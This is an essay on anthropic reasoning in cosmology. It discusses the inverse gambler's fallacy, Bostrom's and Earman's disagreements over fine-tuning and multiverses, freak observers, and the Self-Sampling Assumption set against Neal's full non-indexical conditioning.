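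Hacking (1987) had published the argument in *The Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* three months before Earman's paper appeared. In his example, which Bostrom quotes, a gambler walks into a room, sees a pair of dice land on a double six and decides that there have probably been quite a few rolls already. But the roll he saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six, however many came before it. Hacking thought cosmologists made the same mistake when they inferred Wheeler's long series of universes from fine-tuning.

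Leslie, McGrath and Whitaker each replied in 1988 that Hacking had left out the selection effect. His gambler could have walked in on any roll, but nobody can observe a lifeless universe. Suppose a doorman admits the gambler only when a double six comes up. His chance of getting in is about 3 per cent with one roll and 64 per cent with 36, so getting in gives him good reason to think there were many rolls. Earman does not consider a case like this, although his paper is about selection effects. He does mention that Leslie had disowned the fallacy.

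In a later paper, *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie agrees that the anthropic principle is a tautology but thinks that tautologies can matter. If three groups of five tigers went into a thicket and only fourteen tigers came out, arithmetic gives you a reason to stay away. To make his positive case, he imagines a single fly on an otherwise empty stretch of wall. When a bullet hits the fly, you suspect that a marksman aimed at it or that many bullets are hitting the wall. Whether flies cover some distant part of the wall doesn't matter. Likewise, we need not know whether life could flourish under utterly different physics, only that it would be rare among universes with our basic laws and somewhat different constants.

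The marksman stands for design, which Leslie takes seriously, and the many bullets stand for a multiverse. Leslie admits that firing more bullets does not make any particular bullet more likely to hit. Similarly, other universes could only have made it likely that constants suitable for life would turn up "somewhere or other". But someone could speak of "our universe" only where such constants had turned up.

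### Bostrom's reply to Earman

In a note to his chapter, Bostrom agrees with Earman that anthropic reasoning reduces puzzlement only if a suitable multiverse exists. But he denies that the prospect of reducing puzzlement is "no ground whatever" for believing in such a multiverse.

He does not defend puzzlement as a guide, however. Leslie and others had relied on a distinction between improbable events that are surprising and those that are not. When someone wins a lottery with a billion tickets, nobody else is surprised. If one person wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each, everyone suspects cheating, although the odds are also one in a billion. The philosopher Paul Horwich had analysed such cases in 1982. Roughly, he held that an event is surprising if our beliefs made it very improbable, if it casts serious doubt on those beliefs, and if it would be almost certain on some rival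 view that is unlikely but not wildly so.

Bostrom thinks this may be the best available account of surprise, but that it doesn't help here. To apply it, one must already know how probable fine-tuning would be if there were many universes, and how strongly fine-tuning counts against there being only one. Anyone who knew this could apply Bayes' theorem directly, without appealing to surprise. Bostrom and Earman therefore both reject the inference from puzzlement, but they disagree about whether any argument for many universes remains without it.

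Bostrom argues through a parable. An angel knows that God has gone to create either one universe or many, and thinks the two equally likely. A messenger returns and reports that a particular universe, $\alpha$, exists. What the angel should conclude depends on how the messenger learned this. If he picked $\alpha$ at random from all possible universes and then checked whether God had made it, its existence suggests that God made many. If he just looked at whatever was there, he was bound to find some universe, so the news that it was $\alpha$ is no evidence either way.

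Our own position is different again, because we could only have found a universe with observers in it. Bostrom therefore has the messenger look for one of those, and describes two versions:

- **Case 3a.** God had set out to make at least one universe with observers. The messenger was certain to find one, so his report gives no support to a multiverse.
- **Case 3b.** God left the matter to chance, and any universe he made was unlikely to contain observers. The messenger was more likely to find one if God made many universes, so his report supports a multiverse.

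If fine-tuning is real and nobody arranged it, our situation resembles 3b. Say that each universe has a chance of 0.001 of permitting life, that life then appears, and that God made either one universe or 1,000. The chance that at least one universe permits life is 0.001 if there is only one. If there are 1,000, it is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

The report turns even odds into odds of about 630 to 1 in favour of the thousand universes.

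Adding more universes soon stops helping. With 10,000 the chance is already 0.99995, so a theory with a million universes gains almost nothing over a theory with 10,000. One might expect the larger number to do better, since it gives $\alpha$ itself more chances to exist. But it also gives the messenger more universes to report instead. If God creates $k$ universes with observers, chosen at random from $K$ possible ones, and the messenger picks one of the $k$ at random, then

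$$\Pr(\text{he reports }\alpha)=\frac{k}{K}\times\frac{1}{k}=\frac{1}{K},$$

whatever $k$ is. This treats our view of the universe as a random pick from those available to observers, an assumption that Bostrom defends later in his book.

### The objection from "this universe"

The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that arguments of this kind use the wrong evidence. They rely on the fact that some universe permits life, when we know more specifically that this one does.

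| Evidence | Probability if there is one universe | Probability if there are 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some universe permits life | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| This universe permits life | 0.001 | 0.001 |

White compares universes to independent rolls of a die, so the number of others does not affect how ours came out. He appeals to the rule of total evidence, under which we may not replace a specific piece of evidence with a vaguer one. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, repeats White's example, in which White feels sick and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that someone in the room feels sick, and someone does, but it has no bearing on whether White does.

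Bostrom replies that universes may not be independent, since they have common causes in models based on inflation. This is true, but common causes do not by themselves make our constants more likely when there are more universes. His more interesting argument is from symmetry. White accepts that learning that some universe permits life would favour a multiverse. In the example, this moves the odds from even to 630 to 1. On White's view, learning that the universe in question is $\alpha$ returns the odds to even, so learning that it was some other universe, $\beta$, would have to raise them further. Bostrom sees no reason why $\alpha$ should count against many universes when any other would count in their favour.

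White could give a reason for the asymmetry. If $\alpha$ exists on either hypothesis and $\beta$ exists only if there are many universes, then finding life in $\beta$ would prove that there are many, so we should expect the asymmetry. This reasoning depends on whether we may assume that $\alpha$ was going to exist anyway. I think Bostrom has the better argument here, because nobody picked out $\alpha$ in advance. We single it out as the universe we are in, which presupposes that it permits life. If God had made only one universe and it had been lifeless, nothing would have made that universe $\alpha$.

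In *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005), Juhl accepts that the fallacy is real but denies that the argument for many universes commits it. Draper, Draper and Pust defend White in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes* (2007) with an analysis of total evidence.

Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that White and Hacking have misdiagnosed the gambler's mistake. In his example, a coin toss decides whether an urn contains one ball or two, and further tosses decide whether each ball is big or small. A small ball comes out. If the hole was too narrow for big balls, the chance of this was 1/2 with one ball in the urn and 3/4 with two, so the probability of two balls rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If the hole was wide enough for either size, the chance was 1/2 in both cases, so the probability of two balls stays at 1/2.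 You see one specific ball whichever hole it came through, so the gambler's mistake can't be explained by his having seen a particular roll. He goes wrong because he could have seen a roll with any result.

White answers cases like this by imagining many sleepers, each with a partner who rolls two dice and wakes that sleeper only on a double six. If you wake, you learn that your own partner rolled a double six, but nothing about how many other sleepers there are. Similarly, White argues, life in another universe would have meant other people, not us. Bradley disagrees because he thinks another universe could have met whatever conditions our existence requires.

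Goff adds a case in which the person reasoning does not exist before the dice are rolled. Jane learns that a doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg she came from, and went ahead only because of a double six. She would be foolish to conclude that many other doctors had also rolled dice. That seems right, but Bostrom's method does not support that conclusion either. The world would have been full of people whatever the doctor rolled, so Jane's situation is more like Case 3a. By contrast, a single universe with a 0.001 chance of containing people would probably have contained nobody.

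Goff's main argument is against some defenders of the multiverse, who suggest that our universe could not have had other constants and still been the same universe. If they were right, more universes would make it more likely that ours exists. Goff argues that on the theory physicists discuss most, which combines eternal inflation with string theory, our universe could have had other constants and might have been lifeless. If he is right, this is a problem for Bradley, who says that a universe is $\alpha$ because of its properties. It is less of a problem for Bostrom, who needs only that $\alpha$ was not certain to exist.

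The dispute is still open. *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse* (Saad 2025) also considers our planet, which seems improbably suited to life too, and astronomers have found many other planets. *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse* (Boyce 2025), presented at a physics conference in December 2025, defends White's objection against the reply from selection effects.

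### Earman's own formula

Earman's defense of the steady-state theory puts him in an awkward position here. His formula for the total evidence includes $\Pr(L|T)$, the probability of life on a given theory, and he used it to defend the steady-state theory, which makes places fit for life plentiful. Replacing "places" with "universes" gives the argument for a multiverse. In the example above, $\Pr(L|T)$ is 0.63 for a thousand universes and 0.001 for one.

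Earman cannot easily use White's objection, either. White argues that the number of other universes is irrelevant because we know that *this* one permits life. The same reasoning would make the number of other habitable places irrelevant, since we know that *this* place permits life, and the steady-state theory would then lose the support Earman offered it.

Earman could reply that we already know that life exists, so its probability is 1 on every theory and it cannot favour any of them. This is an instance of the problem of old evidence. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) reports that Stephen Leeds used it against the multiverse argument in 2007, and that Juhl answered with cases in which our existence is plainly evidence. It is strong evidence, for example, against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual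 Histories?* (2026) grants that we could not have observed a lifeless world, but denies that this settles whether life should count as evidence. Even if the reply worked, Earman would have to give up his point about the steady-state theory and accept that Harry could learn nothing about his accident from having survived it.

He does better to insist that the constants have no objective probability. The figure of 0.001 is invented, and no known process sets the constants at random. The philosopher Simon Friederich notes that McGrew and colleagues made a similar objection in 2001, that we have no independently motivated probability distribution over the possible values. Without one, nobody can say that constants suitable for life are objectively improbable.

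But Earman's comparison with the steady-state theory also needed a probability of life in "a typical big bang universe". He had no objective figure for that, so he relied on a reasonable judgement, as Bayesians often do. Bostrom asks only for this kind of judgement, since he distinguishes physical chances from rational degrees of belief. If rough judgements are good enough for comparing two cosmologies, they seem good enough for the constants too.

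But the prior odds also depend on rough judgements, and Earman's caution is more persuasive here. If the prior odds are a million to one against a thousand universes with varying constants, the factor of 630 still leaves them at about 1,600 to one against. Bostrom says that fine-tuning supports a multiverse only to the extent that multiverse theories are simpler and more elegant than their rivals. Independent evidence for a process that produces universes with different constants would improve the prior odds, and Earman was right to ask for it.

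## How Bostrom's Anthropic Bias sorts and replaces the principles

Bostrom counted more than thirty anthropic principles in the literature when he wrote *Anthropic Bias*. In the third chapter, *Anthropic Principles*, he divides them into those that express an observation selection effect, those that state a speculative hypothesis about the world, and those "too muddled or ambiguous to make any clear sense". He is interested only in the first kind, and he argues that even these principles are too weak for what cosmologists need them to do.

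Bostrom discusses Earman's views on puzzlement in the previous chapter but mentions him only once in this one, in a footnote. There he dismisses PAP as irrelevant to his subject and refers readers to Earman for criticism of it. He also describes a version of PAP that Earman had not considered, in which Barrow and Tipler combine it with Everett's many worlds. They hold that every branch of the universe's wave function must contain intelligent life, so a universe that would end before life evolved does not exist. This version needs no collapse of the wave function and so avoids Earman's charge of double dealing, but only by ruling out lifeless branches.

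### The hodgepodge

Bostrom calls his survey of the bad principles "Anthropic hodgepodge". His main example of speculation is the final anthropic principle. Tipler later turned it into the "Omega Point Theory", in which the universe collapses and computers draw enough energy from the collapse to give their inhabitants infinite subjective time. Astronomers can test whether the universe will collapse, as the theory requires, and Bostrom reports that the evidence already suggested that it would not. Like Earman, he is willing to treat the idea as a hypothesis. He objects to calling it a principle because the name makes a guess look like a rule of method.

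Bostrom gives the word "must" in the strong principle as an example of ambiguity, asking whether the necessity is logical, metaphysical, physical, or even theological or ethical. Barrow and Tipler had themselves suggested three readings: someone designed the universe to produce observers, observers bring it into being, or it could not exist without an ensemble of other universes. These are quite different theories, and none of them describes a selection effect. Even the third does not, because a selection effect requires only that other universes exist, not that ours depends on them.

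Bostrom finds a different fault in Barrow and Tipler's version of the weak principle, which says that the values we observe for physical quantities are restricted by the requirement that carbon-based life can evolve somewhere. They called this a tautology, but Bostrom points out that the claim that all observers contain carbon is not a tautology. Observers with some other chemistry might see values that would rule out carbon-based life. Earman missed this and counted Barrow and Tipler's version among the principles he found close to tautologies.

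Earman had a good reason to emphasise carbon, though, since Dicke's argument depends on our chemistry. The two positions are compatible because a general rule about selection effects should cover every possible observer, while anyone applying it should use everything they know about themselves, including their chemistry.

Carter's principles belong to the first category, though Bostrom finds their wording vague. He prefers Leslie's versions. Under Leslie's WAP, observers find themselves only at places and times where observers are possible, and his SAP is the same claim about universes. Both are openly tautological. Bostrom quotes Leslie's defence that a tautology can still help to explain something, which uses lions in place of the tigers. He adds that the difficulty is whether the tautology applies. Leslie's SAP would be true even if ours were the only universe, but then it could not help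 to explain fine-tuning.

Up to this point Bostrom's diagnosis is close to Earman's:

- Carter had a sound idea about selection effects, and later writers gave its name to claims that have little to do with it.
- The weak and strong principles, so far as they are sound, apply one idea on different scales. Earman had noticed that SAP becomes a broader WAP once it relies on a superworld.
- Neither principle gives humanity a leading role. Bostrom even calls anthropic reasoning "anti-teleological", because a selection effect offers an alternative to design.

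Friederich cites both of them, among others, for criticism of the anthropic principle's "less plausible cousins".

### Freak observers

Bostrom then raises a problem that Earman did not consider. In a universe with infinitely many planets, anything that has some fixed chance of happening on each planet will almost certainly happen somewhere, however small the chance. This applies to the origin of life and to much stranger events. Black holes emit random radiation, which has a minuscule chance of taking the form of any object. Stephen Hawking and Werner Israel gave the examples of a television set and Charles Darwin. A black hole could therefore emit a human brain that seems to remember reading an instrument that never existed. Bostrom calls such brains "freak observers".

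He defines a Big World as one so large and so random that, with high probability, somebody in it makes every possible human observation. This makes it hard to see how evidence could ever tell two Big World theories apart. Let $B$ be the proposition that we live in a Big World, $T$ a theory, and $E$ the proposition that someone makes a certain observation. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(T\,|\,E\,\&\,B)=\frac{P(E\,|\,T\,\&\,B)}{P(E\,|\,B)}\times P(T\,|\,B).$$

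Somebody makes the observation whether or not $T$ is true, so the numerator and denominator are both close to 1, and the probability of $T$ stays about the same.

Bostrom's example is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Astronomers have measured its temperature at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero (2.7 K). Suppose one theory agrees with this measurement and a rival predicts 3.1 K. If both theories describe a Big World, each implies that somebody, somewhere, has readings of 2.7 K, so the astronomers' readings seem to be no evidence for either. The same argument would undermine the evidence from any other scientific experiment.

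A sceptic who worries that we might be dreaming claims only that our observations could be illusions, whereas a Big World theory implies that somebody is having each possible illusion. The problem also arises without black holes. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that equipment fails and people commit fraud, so almost any observation has at least a one in a billion chance of being wrong. The part of the universe we can see may well contain more than a billion inhabited planets, in which case many astronomers have probably been badly misled already.

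The older anthropic principles don't help, because they only rule out our being somewhere without observers, and a freak observer can turn up anywhere, even in a universe whose constants would never let life evolve. To dismiss these cases, we need to be able to say that freak observers are rare and that we are therefore probably not among them.

### The Self-Sampling Assumption

Bostrom replaces the principles with the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. In the book's fifth chapter, *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, he uses it to solve the temperature problem. He first replaces the evidence that *someone* has readings of 2.7 K with the evidence that *we* have them. He then sets the probability of our having them under each theory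 equal to the fraction of observers who would have such readings if the theory were true.

Suppose, for illustration, that 99.9 per cent of the observers who measure the cosmic microwave background find 2.7 K if that is its real temperature, and that one in a million find 2.7 K if it is really 3.1 K.

| Evidence | Probability if the background is at 2.7 K | Probability if it is at 3.1 K |
|---|---|---|
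| Someone has readings of 2.7 K | about 1 | about 1 |
| We have readings of 2.7 K | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

The first row leaves even odds unchanged, while the second turns them into odds of 999,000 to 1 in favour of 2.7 K, which is the sort of confidence astronomers have.

The rule also covers the earlier principles. A sample of observers cannot come from a region or universe that has none, so SSA, like Leslie's WAP and SAP, gives zero probability to our finding ourselves in one.

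Ludwig Boltzmann's 1895 attempt to explain why our surroundings are so orderly shows what SSA adds to the anthropic principles. He suggested that the universe as a whole is in a state of maximum disorder, and that we live in a region that became orderly by chance, since life could not exist anywhere else. This fully satisfies WAP. The standard objection is that life needs a much smaller orderly region than the one we see, and small regions would form by chance far more often than large ones. By SSA, Boltzmann's theory then implies that we should almost certainly find ourselves in a small region, so our observations count heavily against it. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar thought Boltzmann could reasonably reply that a few observers would still see a large region. Bostrom answers that this reply would protect any theory of a big enough universe from any evidence.

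### Does total evidence make the rule unnecessary?

Earman held that the rule of total evidence already justifies any sound inference an anthropic principle can support. Bostrom partly agrees, because he appeals to the same rule when he replaces "someone" with "we". (This is consistent with his reply to White, who also insisted on the more specific evidence. Bostrom disagreed with White about how probable that evidence is if there are many universes.) But the rule only determines which statement to use, not how probable a theory makes that statement. Bostrom thinks we need SSA, or something very like it, to get from a fraction of observers to a probability for ourselves.

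Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, offers the best case for Earman's side. In his method, "full non-indexical conditioning", you take account of everything you remember, however trivial, but treat it only as evidence that *someone* with exactly those memories exists. You never use the fact that this person is you, and you don't need a reference class.

To see how it works, let $N$ be the number of observers who might have had your memories, $\varepsilon$ the tiny chance that any one of them has all your memories apart from the temperature reading, and $p$ the chance that a reading comes out at 2.7 K. If these chances are independent, the probability that someone has all your memories is

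$$1-(1-\varepsilon p)^N\approx N\varepsilon p,$$

provided that $N\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1. With $p$ equal to 0.999 on one theory and 0.000001 on the other, the odds are again 999,000 to 1. The misled astronomers elsewhere do no harm, because they do not share the rest of your memories.

Neal's method also repairs Earman's treatment of Dirac. Total evidence seemed to favour Dirac's theory because the theory allows habitable planets to last indefinitely. But the extra observers live in later eras, when they would measure an older universe and weaker gravity, so none of them has our memories. If the two theories predict about the same number of observers in our era, our memories are equally probable on both, and Dicke's reply holds without any assumption about random sampling.

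However, the approximation fails in a Big World. If $N$ is large enough, someone almost certainly has your exact memories on either theory, and the evidence stops favouring one over the other. Neal estimates that this would take a universe roughly $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times the size of the part we can see, even if each neuron in the brain stores only one bit of information. He advises against drawing conclusions from such fantastic assumptions. That is sensible for most purposes, but Bostrom's problem is about theories on which the universe is infinite. Cosmologists take these theories seriously, and Neal's method does not replace SSA in dealing with them.

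Neal's method has another consequence that Earman would not have liked. The more observers a theory predicts, the more likely it is that one of them has your memories. Bostrom imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" choosing between two otherwise equally good theories, one predicting about ten intelligent species and the other ten trillion. Provided exact duplicates remain unlikely, Neal's method favours the second by about a trillion to one before anyone has made any astronomical observations. Neal defends this kind of result where the theories disagree about how densely observers occur, but thinks we can draw no clear conclusion where they disagree about the size of the universe.

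In the example of the angel and the messenger, a thousand universes had an advantage of 630 over one, and adding more soon made no difference. On Neal's method, the advantage would be 1,000 for a thousand universes and a million for a million, until duplicates became likely. The most thorough version of Earman's claim about total evidence therefore supports many universes much more strongly, although Earman said fine-tuning could not provide such support.

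Other approaches reach the same conclusion as Neal's. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2022), by Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell, compares three leading theories of self-locating evidence (evidence about where or who one is in the world). One is self-sampling, another treats one's own existence as a reason to believe in many observers, and the third works much like Neal's method. All three imply that fine-tuned life in our universe is evidence for a multiverse. The paper also proves that any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions has the same implication.

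### The price of a reference class

SSA has a cost that Neal's method avoids, because somebody has to decide which observers belong in the reference class. Bostrom shows why this matters in his fourth chapter, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. A machine tosses a fair coin. Whatever the result, it creates a man with a black beard in Room 1. If the coin lands heads, it also creates a man with a white beard in Room 2. You find that you have a black beard. By SSA the chance of this was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so

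$$P(\text{heads}\,|\,\text{black beard})=\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times1}=\frac13.$$

If the machine would have put a rock in Room 2 instead, the probability of heads remains 1/2, because you could not have been a rock. The answer is less clear if it would have created a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal, because your belief about the coin toss then depends on whether a creature that may not exist would have counted as the right kind of observer.

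Neal objects that no fact about the world settles this question. People may also disagree about prior probabilities, but those are at least beliefs about facts. His main example is the Doomsday argument, which Leslie defended. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If you are a random sample from all humans who will ever live, your early place is a thousand times more likely if there will be 200 billion of us than if there will be 200 trillion, so you should expect humanity to end sooner than you had thought. Neal considers it absurd that this conclusion should depend on the choice of reference class. Bostrom considers the argument inconclusive, and he later replaces SSA with a rule that uses more information about one's own position.

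The temperature case is much safer, because adding people who never measure the background shrinks both fractions in the table by the same factor and leaves the odds unchanged. The reference class only has to be wider than the set of people who already have exactly our readings. Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin, whose 2008 paper Bostrom summarises in his *Preprint archive*, propose counting everyone who has the same information before an experiment and seeing how many of them get each result. In his last chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom generalises the point: the fewer restrictions an argument needs to place on the reference class, the more rigorous it is. By that standard, his answer to freak observers is much more rigorous than the Doomsday argument.

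### Reasoning as if one were a random sample

Earman objected to random sampling from all the universes that big bang theory allows, whereas SSA samples only from observers who actually exist. If there is just one universe, SSA therefore samples only from the observers in it.

Bostrom also agrees that no one selected us at random. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott had proposed that your location among intelligent observers is "picked at random", and Bostrom asks who did the picking. He imagines God pinning a map of the multiverse to a door, throwing darts at it, and creating a body with a soul wherever one lands. There is no evidence for anything of the kind, and anthropic reasoning would be hard to defend if it needed such a story. Bostrom uses the story, as Earman uses his Cosmic Dart Board, to argue that talk of random selection needs either a physical process or a different interpretation.

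The words "as if" make the interpretation different. Bostrom defends them by imagining a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells. Ninety are painted blue on the outside and ten red, and each holds one prisoner. You are one of the prisoners and know nothing else about your cell. Most people agree that you should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue. This holds whether a lottery assigned the cells or the laws of nature had always determined who would be where, so long as you cannot work out your cell's colour from those laws. If all the prisoners must have the same degree of confidence, 90 per cent is also the only level at which a bookmaker cannot offer them bets that they are sure to lose as a group.

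Earman could reply that this is the "veil of ignorance" again, and that the remedy is to find out the colour of the cell. But in the temperature case we already know our readings, and we still need to know how strongly each theory would have led us to expect them. Earman himself accepted that a superworld would remove the puzzle about isotropy, because nearly all the regions with observers would be isotropic. To get from "nearly all observers see this" to "it is no surprise that *we* see it", he has to take the step that SSA permits.

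Earman was right that the reasoning does not depend on minds. *Anthropic Bias* adapts Leslie's example, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in another, by using balls instead of people. If you have a green ball and don't know which group it came from, the larger group is still the better guess.

### When freak observers are the majority

Bostrom's solution relies on freak observers being rare. Some cosmological theories imply the opposite, that brains formed by random fluctuations, known as Boltzmann brains, vastly outnumber ordinary people. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft paper by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), examines what follows if we must give equal probability to being any of the observers in a world. Suppose that good scientific evidence supports a theory on which most people with our evidence are Boltzmann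 brains. We could reject the theory despite the evidence or conclude that we are probably hallucinating, but we could not accept the theory and still believe that we are ordinary people.

One way out is to be biased in our own favour and give less probability to being a deceived observer. The draft shows that this has a strange result. On Monday there is one observer, who is not deceived and who dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. Heads produces a deceived observer on Tuesday, and tails an undeceived one. Say that being deceived gets a tenth of the usual weight. On Monday heads and tails should be equally likely, so each gets a weight of 1. Tuesday adds 0.1 to heads and 1 to tails, and

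$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{1+0.1}{(1+0.1)+(1+1)}\approx0.35.$$

A preference for not being deceived has made a fair coin look biased before anyone tosses it.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) takes a position closer to Earman's. It separates uncertainty about what the world is like from "pure" self-locating uncertainty, where you know which world is actual and are unsure only of your place in it, and argues that rationality does not require us to assign any particular probabilities in the pure cases. Uncertainty about which universe we occupy within a multiverse is one of these cases. Bostrom had left room for such a view, since he did not insist that rationality requires SSA and thought it worth studying as long as many intelligent people, on reflection, reason in accordance with it. That is a modest basis for a rule meant to connect cosmology to its evidence, but the example of the two temperatures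 shows why it is hard to do without such a rule.
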